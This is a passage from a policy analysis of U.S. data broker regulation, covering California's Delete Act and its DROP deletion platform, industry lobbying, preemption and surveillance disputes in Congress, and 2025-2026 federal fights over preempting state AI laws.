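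### A registry without a working right to delete

The 2019 registry law, AB 1202, required brokers to give the attorney general little more than their names and addresses each year. The penalty for not registering was $100 a day. By May 2023 the list had 496 brokers, each with its own procedure for privacy requests.

Someone who contacted all 496 might still have had little data deleted, because the CCPA let people delete only data that a business had collected "from the consumer", and brokers get their data from other sources. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2023) said this loophole "does not exist". Opponents of the Delete Act pointed out that a company that receives a deletion request must also notify the companies it sold the data to.

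The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 362* (2023) makes a convincing case that separate deletion requests were inadequate. A consumer would have to send one to every business that had ever collected data about her, and a broker could buy new data about her the next day. The legislature has since changed the rule for ordinary businesses too, which from January 2027 must also delete data they obtained from others, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already require this.

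### The campaign against SB 362

California's legislature had also stopped data broker bills in committee. In 2014 it shelved a bill that would have let people see the files brokers kept on them, stop the sale of their data and enforce those rights themselves. In 2022 a bill by Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, died in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Becker tried again in 2023 with SB 362, the Delete Act.

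The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and Mactaggart's group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, sponsored the bill. Its supporters included Attorney General Rob Bonta and more than 30 organizations, among them Planned Parenthood's California affiliates and many legal aid groups. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion the year before, and the Assembly committee's analysis described how reporters had paid a broker just over $160 for a week of data on visits to more than 600 Planned Parenthood sites. The analysis also discussed LexisNexis's sales of data to immigration authorities. Both examples connected brokers to issues on which California Democrats had already passed laws.

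The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 362* (2023) lists 24 opponents of the bill, including the state Chamber of Commerce, banking and retail associations, the main advertising trade groups, TechNet, NetChoice, and the credit bureaus Experian and TransUnion. CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade group, sent billboard trucks around Sacramento and set up a website called NotoSB362.org. The Record reported that Chad Engelgau, who ran the broker Acxiom, urged people in advertising to activate their resources against the bill.

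CDIA's *15 Reasons SB 362 Will Harm California* (2023) predicted more identity theft, more unemployment benefit fraud, lost donations for charities, and higher costs for hospitals. It also claimed, without offering a calculation, that the bill would impose "a tax of $30,000 per year on individual consumers" by undermining free services that depend on advertising. That claim is not credible, because all online advertising in the United States brought in about $225 billion in 2023, or less than $700 a person.

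The warning about fraud was more serious, but SB 362, like the federal bill, let brokers keep the data they reasonably needed to resist fraud. This exception answers much of the objection, although a broker that sells mainly for marketing might delete records that would later have helped a fraud investigator.

Advertisers also had a reasonable point about small businesses. A new shop has few customers to learn from, so it may buy data to find more. If that data became scarce, the shop might have to spend more on advertising through Google or Meta, which collect data from their own users. CDIA's *Floor Alert* (2023) objected that the deletion system would not apply to social media platforms and search engines. The gap was real, but extending deletion to the platforms would fix it just as well as dropping the bill would.

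The Assembly passed SB 362 on September 13 by 52 votes to 14, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 31 to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB362* (2023). CDIA's campaign page lists nine business groups that then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom signed it on October 10.

Only one Republican in the Assembly voted for California's Delete Act, according to *California SB 362 Passes Assembly and State Senate by Wide Margins* (Kemp, 2023). Tom Kemp campaigned for the bill and now runs CalPrivacy. The federal DELETE Act has a Republican lead sponsor but still needs 60 votes in the U.S. Senate, while Josh Becker, the state bill's sponsor, needed only 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members. Becker also didn't have to settle whether his bill would override stronger laws in other states, because a state law cannot do that.

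### What the opponents won

The opponents lost the vote but changed the bill.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| New data about someone who has asked for deletion | Brokers could not collect or keep it | Brokers may collect it but generally cannot sell it, and must delete it at least every 45 days |
| How often brokers check for requests | Every 31 days | Every 45 days |
| Choice of brokers | One request covered all of them | People can leave out particular brokers and cancel a request |
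| Audit reports | Brokers sent them to the state | Brokers send them only if CalPrivacy asks |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and CalPrivacy | CalPrivacy |

Some of these changes also helped consumers. Someone who wants a particular broker to keep verifying their identity can now leave that broker out of the request. The change to the collection rule matters more because it lets brokers keep receiving data about people who have requested deletion and hold it for up to 45 days, during which a breach could expose it. Brokers had called a ban on collecting new data unworkable, partly because they often receive large files covering many people.

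The law also exempts companies to the extent that federal credit reporting or financial privacy law, state insurance privacy law, or medical privacy law already covers them. Because of the phrase "to the extent", a credit bureau's marketing business is not automatically exempt.

In 2025 Becker introduced another bill, SB 361, which requires brokers to disclose more when they register. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) lists the new questions. Brokers must report whether they collect data on immigration status, union membership, sexual orientation or biometrics. They must also report whether in the past year they sold data to or shared it with the federal government, a state government, police, developers of generative AI, or buyers from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

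LegiScan's *CA SB361* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 40 to 0. Republicans who had opposed making brokers delete data were willing to make them disclose more. However, CalPrivacy cannot publish whether a broker collects names, email addresses, phone numbers and several device identifiers, according to an official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 361*. The deletion system uses these details to match records, so brokers' answers can help the agency check whether they are looking for the right details.

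### The hidden opt-out pages

The Delete Act also requires each broker to give the state a link to a page explaining how people can use their privacy rights. In August 2025 the news organizations CalMatters and The Markup checked the pages of all 499 registered brokers and found that 35 brokers had added code telling search engines not to list those pages. Someone who searched for one of these companies' names and "delete my data" might therefore never have found the page.

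That finding prompted Senator Maggie Hassan to question five of the companies, four of which answered. Their explanations, which the Joint Economic Committee Minority published in February 2026, suggest that some did not mean to hide anything. Comscore traced its code to a page from 2003 and could not say why anyone had added it. Telesign blamed a tool that hid pages by default. IQVIA and 6sense said the code reduced spam.

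Other answers were less convincing. Telesign said its opt-out options had always been easy to find, but some of the links were in privacy notices of more than 9,000 words. IQVIA suggested that people could find its opt-out form through Google's AI-generated summaries, but when Hassan's staff tried this, the summary did not link directly to the form. Only 6sense said that outside auditors checked both how visible its opt-out options were and how it handled requests.

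The inquiry also produced the $20.9 billion estimate of losses from four breaches at data brokers. For each breach, the staff multiplied four numbers:

- **People exposed:** 147 million at Equifax in 2017, 230 million at Exactis in 2018, 270 million at National Public Data in 2023 and 4.4 million at TransUnion in 2025.
- **Share who suffered identity theft:** just over 30 percent in 2017, falling by a tenth each year after that.
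- **Share of those victims who lost money:** 58 to 69 percent, depending on the year.
- **Typical loss:** $200, the median in a federal survey.

For Equifax, the calculation gives about 47 million victims of identity theft, around 30 million of whom lost a total of roughly $6 billion. That victim count is too high, since the same federal survey series found about 26 million victims of every kind of identity theft in 2016 and 23 million in 2018.

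Exactis adds the most to the total, about $8.5 billion by this method, and is the weakest case. A security researcher found its marketing database open on the internet, but the files reportedly lacked the Social Security and credit card numbers that would have made theft easier.

Using the median loss biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because a few victims lose far more than $200 and raise the average. The errors partly offset each other, but by an unknown amount, so the $20.9 billion figure is best treated as a rough illustration. The case for deletion does not depend on this figure, because a breach cannot expose data that a broker no longer has.

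### How a request works

The state calls its system the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP. Suppose Jane lives in California.

1. **Identity check.** Jane goes to the DROP website and shows that she is a California resident. She can either give personal details for a state identity service to check or sign in through Login.gov, the federal government's shared login system.
2. **Her identifiers.** She enters her name, date of birth, zip code, email addresses and phone numbers. She can add the advertising ID of her phone and identifiers for her car and smart television. Extra details improve the chance of a match, since many brokers have a phone's advertising ID but not its owner's name.
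3. **Hashing.** DROP turns the identifiers into codes that are hard to reverse, as the federal DELETE Act would, and adds them to lists for brokers.
4. **Matching.** Each broker downloads the lists. CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* instructs it to put its own records into a standard format, convert them into codes in the same way and look for matches. The format matters because "(415) 555-0132" and "415-555-0132" would otherwise produce different codes.
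5. **Deletion.** The broker has 45 days to delete the matching data, tell its contractors to do the same and report the result through DROP. If it finds a match but cannot resolve the request, it must at least stop selling the person's data, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*.
6. **Repetition.** The broker must download the lists again at least every 45 days and delete anything new it has acquired about Jane. It keeps a *suppression list*, a minimal record of people who have asked for deletion, so that it can recognize their data if it arrives again.

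The two 45-day periods can run one after the other. If a broker downloaded the lists on August 31 and Jane signed up on September 1, the broker might not see her request until October 15 and could take until November 29 to act on it.

From January 2028, each broker must hire an independent auditor every three years. A broker that fails to delete data owes $200 per request per day, whether or not it has registered, according to Fenwick's *Don't DROP the Ball*. A broker that ignored deletion requests from 450,000 people whose data it held could in theory owe $90 million a day.

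### What DROP cannot reach

Even if every registered broker followed the rules, Jane's request would remove only part of the data about her.

| Data about Jane | After her request |
|---|---|
| A marketing broker's "Sophisticated Shopper" label | Deleted |
| Location history that a broker bought from a weather app | Deleted |
| The same history in the weather app's own files | Stays unless she asks the app's maker |
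| Her house purchase, from public county records | Stays |
| Her credit report | Stays |
| A broker's records for checking identities | Can stay, for that use only |
| A mailing list that a retailer bought last year | Stays unless she asks the retailer |

The exemption for public records matters most for people-search sites. A site could delete a phone number it bought from another company but keep showing the person's address if that came from a property record. Someone hiding from a violent former partner might therefore sign up for DROP and still be easy to find. A law that covers home addresses directly, such as New Jersey's Daniel's Law, would help that person more if it applied to them.

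DROP also depends on brokers identifying themselves, because CalPrivacy has to find unregistered brokers before it can fine them. Like the federal bill, DROP relies on exact matches, so Jane needs to enter her old email addresses as well as her current one.

### Sign-ups, fines and the first months of deletion

Californians submitted more than 18,000 requests in the first two days, according to JD Supra's *A Compliance Wave is Coming*. Sign-ups passed 280,000 by April and 300,000 by June, when CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) also reported a record number of registered brokers. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* reported that more than 450,000 people had requested deletion by about August.

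Signups for California's deletion system are high for a new government website, but they cover only about 1.5 percent of the state's adults. Brokers still have nearly everyone else's data, so neither side's main predictions have really been tested. At this scale, fraud checks and small businesses' advertising are unlikely to suffer much. If 20 or 30 percent of Californians signed up, the industry's warnings would be easier to judge, and the privacy benefits would be much larger.

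CDIA's warning that legislators had underestimated the system's cost has held up better. In 2023 the agency expected to spend about $600,000 a year on it from mid-2026, not counting enforcement. More than 500 brokers now each pay $6,000 a year, over $3 million in total, and the law limits the fee to the reasonable cost of the registry and the deletion system. CDIA also said the program would add to the state's deficit, but brokers are paying for it.

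Most of CalPrivacy's cases against brokers have concerned registration. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and to honor DROP requests. That equals 182 days at $200 a day. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that the agency's first privacy case against a broker ended in a settlement with an Iowa company, over claims that it had failed to register and had demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. Fines of this size should persuade small brokers to register, but they would hardly affect a company the size of Acxiom. The penalties for ignoring deletion requests could be far larger.

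It is too early to tell how well brokers have complied since August. Some could lawfully have taken until late October to finish their first round of deletions, and the first audits are more than a year away. Until then, CalPrivacy will have to rely mainly on brokers' own reports and its investigations. In September it warned that some brokers had given false or incorrect information when registering, and that each day an error stays in the registry can cost a broker $200, even if the mistake was innocent. Those errors are a reason to check brokers' deletion reports as well. The agency has appointed its first chief privacy auditor, Sabrina Boyson Ross, who used to work on privacy and AI policy at Meta.

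Brokers could challenge the Delete Act under the First Amendment, as drug data companies did with Vermont's prescription law and other data companies have done with Daniel's Law. California would have a good answer, because each person, rather than the state, decides whether brokers must delete their data. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the national do-not-call list partly because it blocked only calls to people who had signed up. The exemptions for finance and insurance would be harder to defend, since the Supreme Court objected in 2011 that Vermont had restricted some users of data and not others. Congress could also end the system by passing a federal ceiling like the one in the SECURE Data Act.

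## What the cases have in common, and where they differ

In 2023, California enacted a law that lets people have their data deleted with one request, but the federal bill it copied has never had a committee vote. The table compares these two cases with the other five.

| Case | Who would bear the cost | Backers | Opponents | Where it stopped or passed | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
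| Federal broker bills, 2014 to 2026 | Brokers | A few senators, mostly Democrats; leaders of both parties on the House committee for the KIDS Act | Marketing and credit companies; for the KIDS Act, senators who want a duty of care | Senate committee; the KIDS Act registry passed the House | DELETE Act: fraud checks, credit reports, news. KIDS Act registry: all data about adults |
| Comprehensive privacy bills | Most sizable companies | ADPPA: most of the House committee. SECURE Data Act: Republicans and business groups | ADPPA: California, Cantwell. APRA: Republican leaders, then civil rights groups. SECURE Data Act: Democrats, privacy groups | House committee, all three times | SECURE Data Act: financial companies, public records |
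| Limits on government purchases | Police, intelligence agencies and their suppliers | Privacy advocates in both parties | Biden administration, intelligence committee leaders, sheriffs, RELX | Passed the House in 2024, stalled in the Senate; Montana passed its own | License plate readers, public records, public posts |
| Sales to foreign adversaries; judges' addresses | A few brokers and foreign buyers | Nearly all of Congress | Almost nobody, until Wyden proposed covering everyone | Became law inside larger bills | Apps that sell their own users' data; state judges |
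| Agency rules | Internet providers, brokers or most businesses | Democratic appointees, privacy groups | Republican appointees, business groups | Congress canceled one; agencies dropped two | FCC rule: websites |
| Vermont | Brokers in 2018; larger businesses in 2024 | Attorney general, House committee | Retailers, technology trade groups, governor in 2024 | Registry passed; broad bill vetoed; weaker law passed in 2026 | 2018 law: data about users and past customers |
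| California's Delete Act | Brokers | Privacy groups, attorney general, Planned Parenthood affiliates | Credit bureaus, advertisers, banks | Became law | Public records; data under credit, finance, insurance and medical laws |

The most obvious difference is who bears the burden. Congress's laws on foreign buyers and judges' addresses left brokers' main business alone, and the federal bills that would have changed it have all expired or are still pending. But the burden on companies does not explain every outcome. The Delete Act imposes deletion requirements, audits and yearly fees on more than 500 companies, and the KIDS Act, which would put new duties on the largest online platforms, passed the House by more than two to one.

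### Industry lobbying

Brokers have a lot to lose from a strict law, and most people in their files do not know the companies exist. If lobbying explains the stalling, the side that spends more should usually win, and companies should usually defeat the measures that would cost them most, which in Congress would only require delay.

Two cases fit well with the explanation that industry opposition stalls these laws. In Vermont, retailers and technology trade groups mobilized late against the 2024 bill, and Governor Scott cited small businesses' fears when he vetoed it. The CFPB withdrew its broker rule partly because of a legal objection from the credit bureaus' trade group. California does not fit, because the industry campaigned harder there than in any other case and lost. The SECURE Data Act does not fit either, because business groups support it, yet it has not moved since a House subcommittee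 hearing in June.

People who blame lobbying often cite a total from The Markup. *The Little-Known Data Broker Industry Is Spending Big Bucks Lobbying Congress* found that 25 of 480 companies that had registered as brokers in Vermont or California spent $29 million on federal lobbying in 2020, more than Google's $8.9 million or Facebook's $19.7 million. However, about $18 million of that came from the four biggest spenders, Oracle, Accenture, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte, which mainly sell software, consulting or accounting. Companies whose main business is personal data spent much less, with LiveRamp at $630,000 and Acxiom at $360,000.

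The larger total comes from Incogni, a company that charges people to have their data removed from brokers' files. Incogni's *Data brokers ramp up lobbying efforts, spending $143 million over three years* covers 2020 to 2022 and also includes the companies that own registered brokers. It counts all of an owner's lobbying, on any subject, during the time that company owned a broker. Its total for 2020 is $37.5 million, compared with The Markup's $29 million. Oracle accounts for $42.1 million of the three-year total.

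Only 24 percent of the reports Incogni examined contained a privacy term. If spending on those reports was average, they account for about $35 million of the $143.2 million, and some of that may have gone to other subjects because a single report can cover several. Incogni assumes that the companies were lobbying against privacy rules, but disclosure reports don't include a client's position. LiveRamp and Accenture told The Markup that they favored a federal privacy law, and Accenture wanted it to override state laws.

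The Markup's total excludes trade groups such as the Interactive Advertising Bureau, and neither total covers lobbying in state capitals, where brokers ran their most visible campaign. Other companies also have a stake in privacy bills. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that 11 large technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

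The timing of the spending is weak evidence too. Politico found that brokers spent 11 percent more in the second quarter of 2022, when ADPPA's sponsors released the bill, than a year earlier, according to *Stakeholders indicate stances on proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By Incogni's count, spending had already risen 32 percent in 2021, before ADPPA existed, and rose only 13 percent in 2022. Spending was highest in the third quarter of 2022, at $16.6 million, about 18 percent above that year's quarterly average. Incogni links that peak to the bill.

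In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tested whether money decides such fights. They picked 98 federal policy issues at random and followed each for four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and studied 20,000 lobbying reports, according to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. They grouped the participants in each issue by the outcome they wanted, compared the groups' resources, and recorded which groups got it. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

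An earlier paper from the same project, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues 2007), found that the side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47 percent. Having committee leaders or senior department officials as active allies helped slightly. The paper suggests that money made so little difference because rich and poor groups often joined the same side, and because when one side mobilized, the other usually did too.

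These results do not rule out broker influence. Lobbying could matter most by keeping a subject off the agenda, which a study of issues already in dispute would miss. Leech and colleagues also point out that existing law may reflect the victories of earlier lobbyists, and the data are more than 20 years old. But if the study is right that most attempts to change federal policy fail whichever side is richer, the failure of a broker bill is not in itself a sign that brokers killed it.

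Lobbying has had clearer effects on the text of bills. In California the industry lost the vote but won the right to keep collecting data about people who had asked for deletion. Techdirt's *Data Broker Lobbyists Descend On DC Pushing Loopholes In New Privacy Law* (2022), a hostile opinion piece, reports that brokers won an exemption from ADPPA for "de-identified" data, meaning data without names or other direct identifiers. Three brokers were asking for further exemptions and for a bar on stronger state laws. They were bargaining over the terms of a federal law, and companies have less reason to do that when they expect to block the bill.

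### State law and the right to sue

A second explanation is that Congress cannot agree on whether a federal law should override state laws or whether people should be able to sue. If so, we would expect bills that raise those questions to stall and bills that avoid them to advance.

The KIDS Act comes closest to an experiment on the effect of preemption. In March 2026 the committee approved a version that overrode many state laws, by 28 votes to 24 along party lines (The Washington Times, 2026). In June, a version that displaced only conflicting state laws won 104 Democratic votes on the House floor. But the June version also added privacy protections for minors, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes that House leaders expected White House support, possibly in exchange for later help with a law overriding state AI rules. The comparison still favors preemption as the explanation, since Democrats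 had named it as their main objection in March.

All three comprehensive bills fit this pattern. So does the foreign adversaries act, which overrode no state laws, created no right to sue and passed the House 414 to 0. The states fit in part. A legislature cannot override another state's law, so the dispute over preemption doesn't arise, and 23 states now have general privacy laws. Disagreement over the right to sue can still stop a bill, as it did in Vermont, where it was Scott's first objection.

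The dispute over preemption and private lawsuits cannot explain what happened to the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. That bill restricted government agencies rather than businesses in general, and state privacy laws were not at issue. The dispute also cannot explain why the Data Broker List Act, the DELETE Act and Markey's bills never reached a committee vote. The DELETE Act lets states pass stricter laws and relies on the FTC for enforcement, so it contains neither the limit on state laws that privacy groups resist nor the lawsuits that companies fear.

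A bill that resolved both questions in favor of privacy groups also failed. In a survey of bills from early 2023, IAPP (2023) describes Senator Klobuchar's UPHOLD Privacy Act, which would have banned sales of location data to and from brokers, let people sue, and left stronger state laws in place. It had only Democratic sponsors and expired with that Congress. IAPP expected that interest in children's and reproductive privacy might help a narrower bill pass before a comprehensive one, which proved correct for children's privacy, at least in the House.

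### The government as a customer

Agencies that buy data have unusual influence over Congress because they advise it on the threats the data is supposed to reveal, much of their evidence is secret, and a member who votes against them risks blame after an attack. If this view is right, we would expect Congress to reject limits on what American agencies buy and accept limits that don't affect those agencies.

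The votes on government purchases strongly support this. In April 2024, Speaker Johnson chose a Section 702 renewal bill over rival bills that would have required warrants and stopped agencies from buying Americans' data, according to Fortune (2024). The Senate never voted on the separate ban that the House passed, but Demand Progress (2026), a group that supports the ban, acknowledges that senators did vote on the same idea as an amendment to the renewal. The renewal became law without the amendment. Senators had a chance to adopt the ban and did not, so Senate leaders' other priorities cannot be the only reason it failed.

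In a letter quoted by techyes, a technology news site, sheriffs told House members that they would "keep score" of the votes on the ban. The data broker RELX hired the lobbying firm Venable for the same fight, according to a Politico report cited by the Cato Institute (2024). The sheriffs' threat probably worried members of Congress more than RELX's lobbying did, since voters know their sheriff and few have heard of RELX.

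But the intelligence agencies do not always win. In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years without a warrant rule, in a bill that also banned a digital dollar (Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026)). That version did not become law, and in June, after Trump put Bill Pulte in charge of the intelligence office, the House refused even to extend the program. The agencies' influence depends partly on whether members of Congress trust the people who run them. Montana, which has no intelligence agency, banned government purchases of data from brokers with little trouble.

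The explanation accounts for less outside that case. Police and intelligence agencies did not lead the opposition to the comprehensive bills, the CFPB rule or the Delete Act. They could lose data if people opted out, and RELX's chief privacy officer argued in 2022 that criminals would be among those opting out. But in California, government purchases were an argument for the Delete Act, because legislators objected to LexisNexis's sales to immigration authorities.

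### The many places to stop a bill

A federal bill has to clear every stage within a two-year Congress, so opponents can stop it by winning at any one of them. This should make defeat common whatever the subject, with most bills failing without a vote and successful ones often passing as part of larger packages.

In these cases, no chamber voted down a bill to limit the data trade on final passage. ADPPA cleared committee 53 to 2 but never reached the floor. Both federal laws passed inside larger bills. Children's safety bills have stalled too, even after passing one chamber. The Senate passed its Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, according to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum*, but it expired without becoming law. Two years later the House passed its own version, and senators balked.

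A bill can fail without organized opposition. Leech and colleagues describe an attempt to repeal a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had created in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 business and consumer groups wanted the repeal, and nobody organized against it. The House passed it in May 2000 with only two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, so supporters attached the repeal to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the repeal affordable was gone.

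The Data Broker List Act of 2019 may have failed in a similar way. It would have required little of brokers, had a sponsor from each party and copied a law already working in Vermont. Low priority probably explains its failure better than a secret campaign against it, though nobody has shown which was the cause.

These obstacles apply to every bill equally, so they don't explain why the foreign adversaries act went from introduction to the president's signature in seven weeks. They let any determined objector stop a bill, but someone has to object, or leaders have to have more pressing business. Agencies avoid most of these obstacles when they write rules, yet the three domestic privacy rules still failed, which also suggests that the obstacles are only part of the cause.

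State procedure is simpler, but committees can still stop bills, as California's did with data broker bills in 2014 and 2022. In 2018, the threat of a ballot measure helped there by making delay risky for companies.

### Speech, fraud and definitions

Finally, legislators may have had good reasons to reject these bills. A limit on selling facts may violate the First Amendment, deletion can remove records that help stop fraud, and a poor definition can burden a shoe store but fail to cover a data broker. If such defects explain why the bills stall, sponsors who fix them should gain votes, and the bills that pass should be better drafted than those that fail.

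The First Amendment constrains some laws much more than others. The Congressional Research Service says courts may apply a lenient test to a law that makes companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A law that forbids the use of certain information can face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, if it depends on the information's content. If it affects only commercial speech, courts apply an intermediate test. This fits the state record, where most broker laws require registration and only California's makes brokers act on a single deletion request.

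Legal risk also explains some of the delay, as Scott's veto and the long fight over Daniel's Law suggest. But it cannot explain why Congress has not passed a registry covering everyone's data, which would carry the least legal risk.

Changing a bill to meet an objection has seldom won over the people who raised it. California's bill let brokers keep data they needed to prevent fraud, but the credit bureaus still fought it to the end. Sponsors of the SAFE Act, another bill to end warrantless purchases from brokers, told the Senate that they had included exceptions for emergencies because opponents always warn of delay (Congressional Record). Congress has not passed that bill either.

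The successful measures are no better drafted than the ones that failed. The foreign adversaries act lets a weather app sell its users' locations to a company in Shanghai. The registry in the KIDS Act covers only brokers that know they are selling a minor's data. In both cases the gap kept costs down for American companies, which probably made the measure easier to pass. Lawyers criticize such defects, but they are often the result of a bargain to limit opposition.

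### Five patterns that later events could contradict

These patterns come only from the cases above. Each names an event that would count against it.

1. Congress limits sales of personal data only for a particular group of people or a particular kind of buyer. So far it has protected federal judges and mortgage applicants, and has barred sales to foreign adversaries. A federal law that let any adult make brokers delete their data would contradict this.
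2. Congress will not override the states' general privacy laws unless it also gives people some right to sue. Passing the SECURE Data Act in its present form would contradict this. Passing a bill like ADPPA would not.
3. Congress will not stop American police and intelligence agencies from buying data unless the limit is part of a bill that those agencies need. A separate ban that became law would contradict this. So would a ban enacted after Congress had already renewed Section 702 without one. The first test could come in this year's defense bill, or before the current surveillance certification expires in March 2027.
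4. States will keep passing broker and general privacy laws, but will leave nearly all enforcement to officials. Daniel's Law, which lets people sue, covers only a narrow group. A state general privacy law that let residents sue over most violations would contradict this.
5. A federal rule on domestic data sales that Congress has not specifically ordered will not survive a change of party in the White House. The Justice Department's rule on foreign sales did survive one, in 2025, so the pattern applies only to sales within the country. A CFPB or FTC rule on brokers that one president's appointees finished and the other party's appointees left in force would contradict it.

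## Rules for AI companies, 2025 to 2026: does the pattern hold?

Many of the legislators who fought over data brokers have since fought over artificial intelligence. Ted Cruz, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Edward Markey have been prominent in both disputes. Lori Trahan, who sponsored the DELETE Act in the House, co-wrote the main bipartisan AI bill there in 2026. Both disputes have also involved whether federal law should displace state law. Each comprehensive privacy bill offered some federal rules in return for displacing state laws, but the first AI proposals would have blocked state laws and put almost nothing in their place. Congress has not passed any version.

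### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans put into their budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. The House passed the bill 215 to 214.

The budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it through reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures that requires a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Everything in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. States would have had to pause their AI rules to get a share of the new funds.

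Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. So did Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety laws, but she abandoned the deal about a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Alvarez (2025) recounts for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

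That count exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision. Even so, Republicans held 53 seats and could not find 50 votes for a policy their committee chair had written.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that November with the annual defense bill. President Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all backed a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025), which also cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. The trade group represents large technology companies that would benefit from the pause, so its estimate needs independent support.

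The defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so opponents of the moratorium could threaten to block it. In a letter published by his office, Sen. Markey urged Senate Democrats to oppose the entire bill if it included the moratorium. Fox News reported that Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, three Republicans who had fought the earlier version, welcomed the news that negotiators had left the moratorium out. The bill that Congress passed in December did include provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

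Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), the order also gave two agencies 90 days to act. The Federal Communications Commission had to start work on a federal disclosure standard, and the FTC had to explain how the federal ban on deception might displace state laws that require companies to alter what their models produce. The order also asked White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

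An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and courts do not have to accept an agency's view of which state laws federal law overrides. EPIC, the privacy group that opposed the SECURE Data Act, has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

But the threat of a federal lawsuit can be effective without a ruling. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when they built or used AI for decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. The legislature had already postponed the law once when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that Colorado's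 attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day and that the court blocked the law three days later. Lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected Governor Jared Polis to sign.

Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts this as the task force's first win. It is weak evidence of how a judge would rule in a contested case, because the state had already backed down.

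In Utah, the White House put political pressure on Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia made his defiance part of his campaign for the state senate and won his election in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Trahan, California Republican Jay Obernolte, and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for displacing state laws.

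The draft rules would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), these companies would have to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also cover how they protect their models from theft and how they address risks from models they use internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

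In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. It also said that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

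The line between development and use would be hard to draw. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the law would apply to a product in use, but a company might have to change how it trains its model to comply, and it could then argue that the state was regulating development. Courts would have to settle such disputes case by case, as they would with the broader wording in the SECURE Data Act.

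The three-year limit partly addresses California's objection to the permanent ceiling in ADPPA. But AI can change a lot in three years, and a later Congress could extend the limit.

Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had begun running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Carson also leads a political committee that spends money to elect candidates who favor AI rules, which gave him another way to put pressure on Trahan.

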